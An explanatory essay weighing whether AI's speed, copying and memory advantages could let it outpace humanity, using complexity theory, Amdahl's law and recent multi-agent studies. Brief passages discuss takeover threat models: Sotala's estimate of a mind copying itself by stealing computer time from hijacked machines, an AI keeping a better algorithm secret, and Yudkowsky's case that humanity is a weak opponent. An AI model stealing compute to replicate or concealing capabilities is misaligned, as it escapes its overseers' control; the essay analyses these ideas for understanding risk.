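# Would speed and scale let AI outpace humans? Quantitative advantages and super-polynomial costs

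## What is a quantitative advantage, and what is a super-polynomial cost?

Unlike a brain, a mind that runs on a digital computer can move to faster hardware, use more memory and run in many copies at once. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about how much these advantages matter. Some think an AI that reasoned no better than a person would still leave humans far behind if it thought faster, ran in many copies and kept more in mind at once. Others think the resources needed for the most important gains grow too quickly for that. If each further step in ability multiplies the resources needed, even an enormous lead in resources allows only a few extra steps, and an AI that uses those steps to improve itself will see its gains compound slowly.

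A million-fold speed advantage is a useful test case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the dispute much of its vocabulary, estimated that a software emulation of a human brain running a million times faster than the original could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The estimate appears in the book notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*. The arithmetic is right, since a thousand years divided by a million is just under nine hours, but people disagree about how much further a thousand years of thought would get the emulation than, say, ten.

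### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he distinguishes three forms. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

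A quantitative advantage is having more of a resource that humans also have, such as speed, number of minds, memory or communication bandwidth. A qualitative advantage is a better way of thinking, which more time or more minds of the old kind would not readily supply. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power, most of them quantitative. The resource multiplier, k, is the factor by which one agent's usable computation exceeds another's.

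Extra speed and extra workers have somewhat different effects. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that a group can share only work that splits into parts, that its members spend effort communicating, and that no member works faster than before. Ten people looking for the same fact online find it a little sooner than one person would, while one person running at ten times the speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Extra workers do not help on a serial task, whose steps must come one after another. So a million-fold gain in speed should be at least as useful as a million copies. Grace considers one exception, that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but discounts it because a single fast mind could vary its approach over time. The simplest way to estimate what extra resources can achieve is to assume, generously, that the whole multiplier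 is usable, whether it comes from speed or numbers.

Quantity and quality are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. A person with a pencil, enough paper and enough time can carry out the steps of any computer program, including one equivalent to a cleverer mind. The person could in principle compute anything that mind could, only very slowly, so on this argument a difference in quality is just a difference in speed. The usual reply is that following a procedure differs from finding it. Bostrom illustrates quality with the gap between humans and other animals, and few people expect that a chimpanzee given a thousand extra years would discover algebra. Some hold that even this gap is a difference in quantity, such as the amount of working memory.

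Quantitative and qualitative advantages can be hard to tell apart by how long tasks take. A faster processor shortens every task by the same factor, whereas a better method makes a few hopeless tasks easy and leaves most others unchanged. But a large enough speed-up in a search for designs or proofs can look exactly like insight from outside. Bostrom grants part of this. In Grace's summary, his three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is especially good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, who propose limiting AI's hardware to make it safer, concede that an AI no faster than a human could still be qualitatively superintelligent.

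Complexity theory is the study of the resources that computations need. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) remarks that the quantitative gaps it deals with are usually so vast that one has to treat them as qualitative too. One of his examples is the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book, even though both tasks are reading. The definition of a qualitative advantage needs the word "readily" because more time spent working in the old way might produce the same result in principle, but nobody could supply that much time. Whether an advantage counts as quantitative or qualitative therefore depends a good deal on how fast the required resources grow with the size of the problem.

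### How costs grow

Let n be the size of a problem, such as the number of digits in an integer, stops on a delivery route, or dials on a combination lock. The cost is the number of steps needed to solve the problem.

Cost is polynomial when it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n, such as n^2 or n^3. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n^2 steps, since every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Doubling the length of the numbers therefore quadruples the work. With n^3 steps, doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In both cases, the factor stays the same however large the problem already is.

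The work a problem requires grows exponentially when each added unit of size multiplies it by a constant. Opening a combination lock by trying every setting means trying up to a thousand with three dials and ten thousand with four. The general form is b^n, where n is the size and b is 10 for the lock or 2 for a row of yes-or-no choices. Aaronson compares writing down a thousand-digit number, which anyone can do, with counting up to it. The factorial n!, the number of orders in which a driver can make n stops, grows faster still, because each new stop multiplies the total by a larger number than the last.

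Some costs, such as the quasi-polynomial n^(log2 n), eventually exceed every fixed power of n but grow far more slowly than 2^n. The exponent, log2 n, is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to n, so it rises slowly as n grows. The cost is n^10 when n is 1,024 and roughly n^20 when n is a million.

A super-polynomial (or "supra-polynomial") cost is one that eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. Quasi-polynomial, exponential and factorial costs all qualify. Aaronson acknowledges the obvious objection to equating polynomial with efficient, which is that a method taking 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10000. The exponential method becomes slower only when n passes about 31 trillion, by which point the number of steps for either method has more than 130,000 digits. He defends the classification on empirical grounds, saying that polynomial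 cost has gone with "efficient in practice", and exponential cost with "inefficient in practice", so often that theorists became comfortable treating them as the same.

The classification also ignores constant factors, which are differences in speed or efficiency that do not grow with n. A machine that is a million times faster has this kind of advantage. Complexity theorists leave constant factors out on purpose, but the dispute about AI is about them, so we have to put them back in to find out how much they help.

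### What a million-fold advantage buys

Suppose an agent can run T steps, just enough to solve problems of size n. A rival with k times the resources can run kT steps, enough to solve problems of some larger size m.

If the cost is n^c, then T = n^c and kT = m^c. Dividing the second equation by the first gives k = (m/n)^c, so m = k^(1/c) × n. The solvable size is multiplied by the c-th root of k.

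If a problem of size n takes b^n steps, a solver that is k times faster can handle size m in the same time, where b^m = k × b^n. This gives m = n + log_b(k), where log_b(k) is the number of times one has to multiply by b, starting from 1, to reach k. The solvable size goes up by the same amount whether n was 50 or 50,000. For example, if a lock has ten digits on each dial, a burglar who tries combinations a million times faster can manage six more dials in the same time.

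| Cost at size n | Kind of cost | Effect of k = 1,000,000 on the solvable size |
|---|---|---|
| n^2 | polynomial | 1,000 times as large |
| n^3 | polynomial | 100 times as large |
| n^10 | polynomial | about 4 times as large |
| n^(log2 n) | quasi-polynomial | from 1,024 to about 1,980 |
| 2^n | exponential | about 20 more |
| n! | factorial | from 20 to 24 |

The quasi-polynomial row has no single factor because the exponent grows with the size of the problem. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 would multiply the work by about 2.1 million, so a million-fold advantage doesn't quite double the size. In the factorial row, going from 20 stops to 24 multiplies the work by 255,024. Adding a twenty-fifth would raise that factor to over six million, which is more than a million-fold advantage can cover.

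The lower rows show why one side expects slow compounding. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, a figure they call conservative. At that pace, a million-fold increase takes six years. If a problem of size n takes n^2 steps, the solvable size would slightly more than triple every year. If it takes 2^n steps, the solvable size would rise by 20 in the first six years and by another 20 in the next six. Genewein and colleagues write that progress would be slow if steady gains in capability took exponentially more compute, and exponential if capability grew in proportion to compute. They think nobody can yet say definitively which it will be.

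The shape of the cost curve matters only when an agent takes on harder problems than before. On a problem of fixed size, an agent that is a million times faster finishes in a millionth of the time in every row of the table. Bostrom's claim about a thousand years of work in a working day is of this kind. The arithmetic also doesn't show how much 20 extra units are worth, since a margin of one may be enough in a contest.

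The table also shows that a high-degree polynomial cost can be as prohibitive in practice as a super-polynomial one. At n = 1,024, n^10 and n^(log2 n) both equal about 10^30 steps, which would take a machine performing a billion billion steps a second some 40,000 years. Aaronson's pair of examples is more extreme. A million-fold advantage increases the solvable size by 0.14 per cent on the n^10000 problem, and by about 1.4 billion units on the 1.00000001^n problem. Judging how much an advantage helps therefore requires knowing the exponent or base and the sizes at which people need answers, as well as whether the cost is polynomial.

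A better algorithm can move a problem from one row to another, which no multiplier can do. With a budget of 2^40 steps, about a trillion, a method that takes 2^n steps can solve problems up to size 40, and a million times the budget raises that to 60. If someone then finds a method that takes n^3 steps, the original budget is enough for problems up to a size of about 10,000.

Better methods have reduced the time needed to factor whole numbers into primes, but it remains super-polynomial. Aaronson gives rounded running times of 2^n for trying every possible divisor, 2^(√n) for the best method with a proven running time, and 2^(n^(1/3)) for the fastest known method, whose running time depends on unproved conjectures. The rounding leaves out factors that matter at realistic sizes, but for large enough numbers each of the two improvements saves more time than any fixed-factor increase in speed.

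3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every method for solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case (on the hardest inputs of a given size). On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2 raised to a power of order n log log n / √(log n). That power grows slightly more slowly than n, so the running time is no longer exponential, but it is still super-polynomial. A weaker conjecture from 1990 is still compatible with the new algorithms, and the paper shows that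 many results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis need only slightly smaller exponents if one assumes the 1990 conjecture instead.

According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a Czech news report, the proof checker Lean has verified a version of OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, with a slightly weaker bound than the published paper gives. But The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that the researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review, along with Ryan Williams of MIT.

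A change of row is useful only if it takes effect at input sizes that people will meet, so Anthropic's subexponential algorithm changes nothing for anyone with an actual 3-SAT problem to solve. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that for general 3-SAT it begins to beat the best older algorithms at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, even after several improvements to the method. Majdoddin also argues, using a simplified model of the running time, that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat the older ones below about 2^6000 variables. For comparison, the observable universe holds about 2^266 atoms.

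### Two meanings of a supra-polynomial advantage

The phrase "supra-polynomial advantage" has two meanings, and they point in opposite directions.

A quantitative advantage can mean a gain in ability that requires super-polynomially growing resources. Both agents use the same methods, but one has more resources, and each further unit of ability multiplies the resources needed. This steep growth limits how far the better-resourced agent can pull ahead. If reaching ability n takes 2^n units of resources, an agent with a million times its rival's resources is about 20 units ahead, and must multiply its resources by another million to get about 40 ahead.

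It can also mean a lead that a competitor could close with more of the same resources, but only at super-polynomial cost. In this case the agents use different methods. If one agent solves a problem in n^3 steps and its competitor needs 2^n, the competitor needs about 10^24 times the resources to keep up at n = 100, and about 10^53 times at n = 200. The steep growth in cost now hurts the agent with the worse method. This is a qualitative advantage described in terms of cost. An AI could gain one by finding a better algorithm and keeping it secret, since anyone with a computer could run the algorithm once it was public.

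Both sides of the dispute over speed and scale assume an AI that has more of what humans have. They disagree mainly about gains that require steeply increasing resources. Quantity is enough only if the decisive abilities can be extended with few resources, or if a few extra units are sufficient. Those who doubt that it is enough need resource requirements to rise steeply for abilities such as planning, persuasion and research, which a proof about 3-SAT does not establish.

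## How large are AI's advantages in speed, copying and memory?

The figure of a million comes from comparing computer components with brain components. When we compare the work that present systems produce, the speed advantage is far smaller, and most of the remaining advantage comes from running many copies.

### Speed

Neurons fire about a hundred times a second at most, while transistors can switch billions of times a second, a ratio of over ten million. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be catastrophic for humanity, make this comparison in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). To be generous to the brain, they assume that reproducing one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row, and a digital mind would still be 10,000 times faster. Signals travel along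 the fastest nerve fibres at about 120 metres a second and through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, more than a million times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the 10,000 figure as an illustration of what existing hardware permits, but no working AI system thinks at that rate. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about three quarters of an English word. Large commercial models commonly write about 100 tokens a second, though the rate varies a lot with the model and the hardware. That comes to about 4,500 words a minute, roughly 30 times the speed of ordinary speech.

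Models read text much faster than they write it, because the whole text is available from the start and the chips can process every part at once. At 10,000 tokens a second, a plausible rate for a long document, a model reads nearly 1,900 times as fast as a person.

There is no agreed rate for thought in words, but we can count the steps that must happen one after another. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the "hundred-step rule" from neuroscience. Since neurons fire about a hundred times a second, anything a brain does in one second takes at most a hundred serial steps, however many neurons take part. A language model with 100 layers passes each token through them in order, so at 100 tokens a second it completes 10,000 serial steps a second. This suggests that the model completes serial steps about a hundred times faster than the brain, though the comparison is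 crude because a layer and a round of neural firing do different amounts of work.

| What one compares | Human | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate of one component | 100 a second | billions a second | over 10 million |
| The same, at 1,000 operations per spike | 100 a second | millions a second | 10,000 or more |
| Reading | 240 words a minute | 450,000 words a minute | about 1,900 |
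| Serial steps of thought | 100 a second | 10,000 a second | about 100 |
| Speaking or writing out | 150 words a minute | 4,500 words a minute | 30 |

The lower three rows use round numbers and could easily be off by a factor of several. They are still nowhere near a million.

Most of the shortfall comes from the work each token requires. To produce a token, the chips have to fetch from memory every parameter (a number adjusted during training) that the model uses for it. If the model uses 100 billion one-byte parameters and the memory delivers five trillion bytes a second, fetching them takes 20 milliseconds. A single chip can then write at most 50 tokens a second to one user, no matter how fast its transistors switch. Spreading the model over several chips raises the limit until the chips spend too much time waiting for one another.

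*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls for processors with faster clocks and less data movement. Its examples include wafer-scale chips, which have extremely fast on-chip memory. Such chips already run some models at over a thousand tokens a second. Faster clocks look harder to achieve. Yudkowsky remarked in 2013 that the serial speed of processors had barely risen since 2004.

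A system running at a hundred times human speed would do about five weeks of thinking in a working day, compared with a thousand years for Bostrom's emulation. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, also has to wait for web pages to load and programs to finish, and those don't speed up to match the model.

A small difference in speed can matter a great deal between otherwise equal rivals. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) points out that a mind only 10 per cent faster gains more than an extra month every year.

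### Copying

A person takes two or three decades to become a productive worker, and Sotala cites estimates that raising an American child to 18 cost between $216,000 and $252,000. Copying a digital mind takes only as long as copying the file, and the only significant expense is the hardware to run it.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal platform. If each wrote at 30 times the speed of speech, together they would produce as many words as 900,000 people talking nonstop. The true output is lower because agents spend part of their time waiting, and words are a poor measure of work. Still, one company's agents already produce something like a million times the raw output of a single person, with a factor of 30 coming from speed and the rest from the number of agents.

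If an agent needed a whole AI chip to itself, rented at three dollars an hour, running it non-stop for a year would cost about $26,000. In practice agents share chips, which lowers the cost per agent, because parameters fetched for one agent's next token can also be used for other agents' tokens. Electricity sets a harder limit. If each agent drew a kilowatt, 30,000 of them would need 30 megawatts, and a million would need a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI describes computing power as a "gating factor" for its own research that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

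In 2012, Sotala estimated that a mind could make 12,000 copies of itself by stealing computer time. He started from the largest known networks of hijacked computers, about 350,000 machines, and assumed that personal computers had become a hundred times more powerful and that one mind needed 10^13 operations a second. Anthropic runs more than 12,000 agents, though nobody would claim that each is the kind of mind Sotala meant.

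He also describes an economic limit, following the economist Robin Hanson. Owners keep making copies as long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, which drives wages for that kind of work down to the cost of running the machine. Each copy would then be poor, but the copies could control a great deal of wealth if they cooperated.

Copies can also share what they learn. Sotala imagines a population of minds in which one member masters a skill and passes it to the rest as a self-contained module. Language models do a coarse version of this, since a company trains a model once and every copy has the result. What a single copy learns during a task doesn't reach the others unless somebody writes it down for them or trains it into the next version. Sotala's stronger version requires skills that can be separated cleanly from the rest of the mind, and he leaves open how easy minds are to modify.

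### Memory

Language models have at least three things that people might call memory, and they are not equally good at them.

Language models store an enormous amount of knowledge in their parameters during training. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading eight hours a day about 270,000 years to read. Models retain only part of what they train on and can state errors as fluently as facts, but no individual's knowledge is nearly as broad. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) lists complete knowledge across disciplines among AI's possible advantages, along with speed, copying and uninterrupted work.

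A model's context window is the text it can process at one time. Several commercial models accept a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which would take a person 52 hours to read. Human working memory is tiny by comparison. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites research by the psychologist Gary Klein suggesting that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causal factors and six changes of state. An AI that could run much larger simulations, or follow several lines of inquiry at once while a main process kept track of them all, might predict events noticeably better.

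But the same paper warns against treating working memory as storage. Adding memory chips to a computer that simulated a brain would not enlarge the simulated brain's working memory. People's working memory may differ partly because of how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information, which depends on how the brain is organised. Similarly, a model may fail to use a fact in its context window, so the window's size is only an upper limit on what the model can take into account.

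Of the three, AI's advantage is weakest in memory, specifically in retaining what it learns on the job. A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever it learns has to fit in the context window or in notes it can read later. Once the window is full, older material must be dropped or summarised. By contrast, an employee who has spent a year in a job has built up judgement that nobody wrote down.

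Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, near the top of what its tests could measure. That is impressive for a system that learns so little as it works, but 16 hours is two working days, and many important jobs take years.

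### The case that these advantages are enough

Yudkowsky argues that mostly time separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh, in the sense of "serial causal depth", the number of events that can happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, because the later invention depended on the earlier. If people had made one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years, the conversation would run to about 10^12 remarks. A 2013 processor could run about 10^14 instructions one after another in a day. A mind that could use this depth might make a civilisation's worth of successive discoveries while humans made a few.

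He takes two objections seriously. One is that the first AI capable of this might already be using a large share of the world's computing power, and so be slow and hard to speed up. He thinks this is possible, though he expects better algorithms would then help a great deal. The other is that thinking faster is of little use without faster ways to act and observe. Doubling every astronomer's thinking speed, for example, would mostly leave them "twice as frustrated about telescope time".

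Yudkowsky replies that most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the bottleneck, their owners would run them around the clock, as astronomers and particle physicists do. So researchers must be the bottleneck in most fields. He concedes that once thinking became fast, instruments and factories would become the bottleneck, and new ones take time to build.

Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence might get around this by predicting protein structures by thought alone and then building molecular machines, which he expected "very soon thereafter". Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most single proteins with high accuracy in 2020, but no molecular nanotechnology of the kind he described had followed by 2026. This suggests that going from predicting proteins to building machines takes longer than he allowed, though it doesn't refute him, since AlphaFold isn't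 a superintelligence and designing machines is a further problem. He also doubted that faster hardware would continue to be a key factor and put more weight on algorithms.

Yudkowsky's main example of the effect of adding more minds is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a "World Team" over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and strong young players coordinated the analysis. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov still won, after 62 moves and four months. By Yudkowsky's rough count, this was a win for 10^14 synapses in one skull over 10^18 synapses that could communicate only by talking. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's public forum, which he says substantially weakens the evidence.

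Yudkowsky thinks science has the same trouble. The number of scientists has grown enormously without a matching rise in the pace of discovery, and in his judgement "an extra decade seems much more valuable than adding warm bodies". He therefore argues that humanity is a weaker opponent than it looks. Seven billion people, each with 10^11 neurons, a thousand synapses per neuron and a hundred firings a second, come to about 10^26 operations a second. But most people aren't scientists, and scientists lose time to sleep and paperwork, spend decades relearning what others already know, and share ideas slowly in words. Given these limits, he suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as civilisation applies to the problems that matter. This is a judgement, because he doesn't put numbers on most of the limits.

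How much AI gains from copying depends largely on why science scales badly. If the cause is bureaucracy, slow speech and people who won't give up old theories, AI copies might avoid much of the problem. If discoveries have to come in order, or if problems are getting harder as fast as fields add people, copies will face the same limits as human scientists. Yudkowsky says this too, but he finds the second kind of explanation less plausible. He calls it charitable because it implies that scientists already work together about as well as anyone could.

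Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that a strong advantage on one or two dimensions may be enough. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. Epidemic disease and many local allies also helped the Spanish, so the example supports the argument less clearly than it first seems to.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence, and that a dog that thought faster would still be a dog. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has run the experiment. He notes that an old Intel 286 processor can't transcribe live speech but a fast enough version could, and suggests that a dog might learn chess with thousands of years of training. He concedes that the dog may lack the necessary brain structures, and that the argument is speculation until someone simulates one. A dog is a poor comparison for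 AI that already writes software and does mathematics. More importantly, most of AI's advantage now comes from running many copies rather than from speed.

### Why copies are not speed

Suppose a job would take one worker 100 hours, of which 95 can be split among workers and five must be done in sequence. Ten workers would finish the divisible part in 9.5 hours, so the whole job would take 14.5 hours and go 6.9 times as fast. A hundred workers would need 5.95 hours, and a thousand would need 5.1. A million workers would finish the divisible part in about a third of a second, but the sequential part would still take five hours, so no number of workers could make the job go more than 20 times as fast.

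The general formula is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. Let the job take one unit of time for one worker, and let p be the fraction that s workers can share. The serial part takes 1 − p and the shared part takes p/s, so the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). This limit is 20 when p is 95 per cent and two when p is 50 per cent.

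How much a million-fold advantage shortens a job therefore depends on how much of it comes from speed and how much from copies. An agent that ran a million times faster than a person would finish the 100-hour job in about a third of a second. Suppose instead that the advantage is split roughly as it is for Anthropic's agents, with 30,000 copies each working 30 times as fast as a person. The copies make the job just under 20 times faster, and their speed multiplies that by 30. The job then takes ten minutes, a speedup of about 600, which is still very large but far less than a million.

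The formula does not account for the overhead of coordinating workers. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds an efficiency term E, which turns p/s into p/(sE). If ten agents work together at half efficiency, the speed-up on the same job falls from 6.9 to 4.2. With a constant E, the limit is still 20, but more workers are needed to approach it. If efficiency falls as the team grows, adding workers can reduce the speed-up, and once E drops below 1/s the team is slower than one worker.

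Amdahl's law also assumes the job's size is fixed. Sotala mentions a reply by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems, and that the serial part often stays the same size while the parallel part grows. In the same 100 hours, a thousand workers could spend five hours on the serial part and then do 95,000 hours' worth of divisible work. Copies are good for increasing the amount of work done, such as testing a thousand drug candidates where one laboratory would test one, but they do much less to speed up a result that depends on a long chain of earlier results.

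Liu and colleagues propose a "serial scaling hypothesis" that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem parallel if circuits of polynomial width can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some power of log n, where n is the input size, and inherently serial otherwise. Width is how many operations happen at once, and depth is how many must happen in turn. For an input of size one million, log2 n is about 20, so a depth of (log2 n)^2 would be about 400 steps. It is widely believed, but unproved, that some problems solvable in polynomial time are inherently serial.

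Rule 110, the simplest example given, is a row of cells, each on or off, that changes step by step. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Eight rules cover every case, yet the system can imitate any computer program. If the standard assumption is right, no general method can use a polynomial number of processors to skip ahead to a distant row. Billiard balls bouncing off one another can also imitate a computer, so the same limit applies to predicting their motion exactly.

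The hypothesis applies to language models too. A single pass through a model's layers has a fixed depth, and each new token adds another pass, so models do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning. Liu and colleagues also note that making a network shallower often requires making it exponentially wider. In such cases, replacing speed with copies takes a super-polynomial number of copies.

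The paper acknowledges two limits. Its results concern the worst case, so most instances that people meet may have parallel shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be both good enough and easy to parallelise. Its definition is also strict, because a problem that many processors could cut from a million steps to a thousand would still count as inherently serial, even though that speedup would be very useful in practice.

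### Many agents against one

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on AI agents. They gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 programming subtasks and measured how long each team took. The most parallel sets had 18 independent subtasks, the mixed sets had ten that formed a chain, and the most serial sets had 16 that depended on one another. The experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance to keep coordination easy, and each team used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2).

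Teams gained most on the parallel sets, less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the serial ones, which is the order the law predicts. Even on the parallel sets the average speed-up was only 2.19, significantly below the theoretical limit, although the shortfall came mainly from GPT-5.2 and Gemini. When the agents had to divide the work among themselves, they had problems common in distributed computing, such as conflicting edits and time lost to messages. We can't infer from teams of five what would happen with 30,000 agents, but these problems already occurred on tasks designed to be simple.

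*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured success instead of time. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all on equal computing budgets, in 260 configurations that covered six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On financial analysis, the best kind of team scored 80.8 per cent higher than the single agent (0.631 against 0.349). On a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by between 39 and 70 per cent. On web browsing, the teams ranged from 35 per cent worse to 9 per cent better, and on software repairs every kind of team did slightly worse.

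The transcripts show why. A single agent crafted a wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe and laying out six blocks. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes an instant to look up, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the only necessary work. The financial task did have separate sources to search, and a single agent searching them one at a time didn't cover enough of them.

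Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. If that pattern holds, teams will help less with any given task as models improve, though better models will also take on harder tasks, where teams may help again. The exact threshold is unreliable because Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, and two of the benchmarks used just 20 problems each.

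There are theoretical arguments for both teams and single agents. Tran and Kiela argue for single agents in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026). Their argument rests on the data processing inequality, a result in information theory which implies that a summary can lose information about the original but never add any. An agent that reads a colleague's summary is therefore at a disadvantage to one that did all the work itself. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts. Single agents matched or beat the teams across three families of models, unless the experimenters degraded the single agent's use of its context far enough.

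*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a proof by Tang and colleagues that supports the opposite conclusion, that the advantage of teams grows without limit as tasks involve more steps. The paper then explains the dispute in terms of two effects. A single agent does worse as its task gets longer and its context fills up, while a team loses something at every handoff. Which is better depends on the length of the task and the size of each effect, and both effects can be measured.

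The paper also covers the simplest use of copies, which is to have many attempt the same problem and take the best or most common answer. But copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems. If a model fails on 20 per cent of problems and half of those failures are shared by all copies, no number of attempts brings the failure rate below 10 per cent. A group of people with different training has an advantage here over a group of identical copies.

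These results are only limited evidence against copying. Kim and colleagues and Tran and Kiela show that splitting a fixed budget among agents is often wasteful when the parts of a task depend on each other. Equal budgets are the right way to compare forms of organisation, but an AI company that starts another thousand agents increases its total budget. Neither study tested whether spending a thousand times the budget on agents gets more done.

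Digital minds can also avoid some of the problems that hold human groups back. Yudkowsky complained that no member of the World Team could analyse a position and then copy that state of mind into a hundred others. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) do something quite close to this in *SquidAgent*. They found that existing teams of agents often run slower than a single agent, partly because each worker has to rediscover what the coordinating agent already knows. In their system, each worker starts as a full copy of the coordinator's session. The coordinator also writes a shared set of conventions beforehand so that the workers' pieces fit together. The gain from copying was real but limited, with the system finishing on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

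### A job that divides well

The most striking published case of using many AI copies to finish a job sooner is the port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, reported in July 2026 that about 50 agent workflows had ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. Anthropic had bought Bun the year before, so the account comes from an interested party, but there is little doubt about the size of the job. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. An engineer working eight hours a day would have had to read a hundred lines a minute to get through it all, so machines must have done most of the checking.

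Porting suits this way of working unusually well. The old program determines almost everything the new one should do, so an agent translating one file seldom has to wait for another agent to make a design decision. The code is already divided into files, and agents that follow the same conventions can work on many of them at once. Compilers and tests then show within minutes whether a piece works, with little need for judgement. Choosing the conventions, tracking down faults that appear only when the parts run together, and making the decisions that require the engineer still have to be done in sequence.

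When a job requires human judgement, that judgement soon becomes the slow part. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's forecasts for AI development, cites Amdahl's law and notes that human review of code has already become the company's new bottleneck. Designing Bun was also a much more serial job than porting it. The design took years of decisions, many of which depended on how earlier ones had worked out in use, so extra agents could not have made the later decisions first.

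## Does computational complexity theory limit what a faster AI can do?

For many computational problems, no known method is fast on every input. Several critics of the idea that AI will leave humans behind argue that if the tasks that matter in the world are of this kind, a faster AI will face the same obstacle as humans and be able to solve only slightly larger problems.

### The argument from hardness

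The novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, begins with the example of simulating molecules, which is still hard even though chemists started doing it on computers in the 1950s and a dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing as it did then. To model a molecule exactly, they would have to solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for all its electrons together. The computation required grows so steeply that, according to Naam, nobody does this for more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, and the fastest and least accurate of these take about N^2 steps for a system of size N.

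How much extra computing power helps depends on the method. If the exact calculation required twice as much computation for each added electron, a trillion-fold gain in computing power would allow only about 40 more electrons. The computation required by CCSD(T), which chemists often call their gold standard, grows with roughly the seventh power of the system's size, so the same gain allows molecules about 50 times as large. If the computation grows with the square of the size, the gain allows systems a million times as large. Naam's example therefore supports his argument best where people need very accurate answers.

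*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quotes a related argument by former Microsoft chief technology officer Nathan Myhrvold. Theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers to solve. Myhrvold infers that, at least for now, people who can push forward the boundary of hard problems need not fear running out of work.

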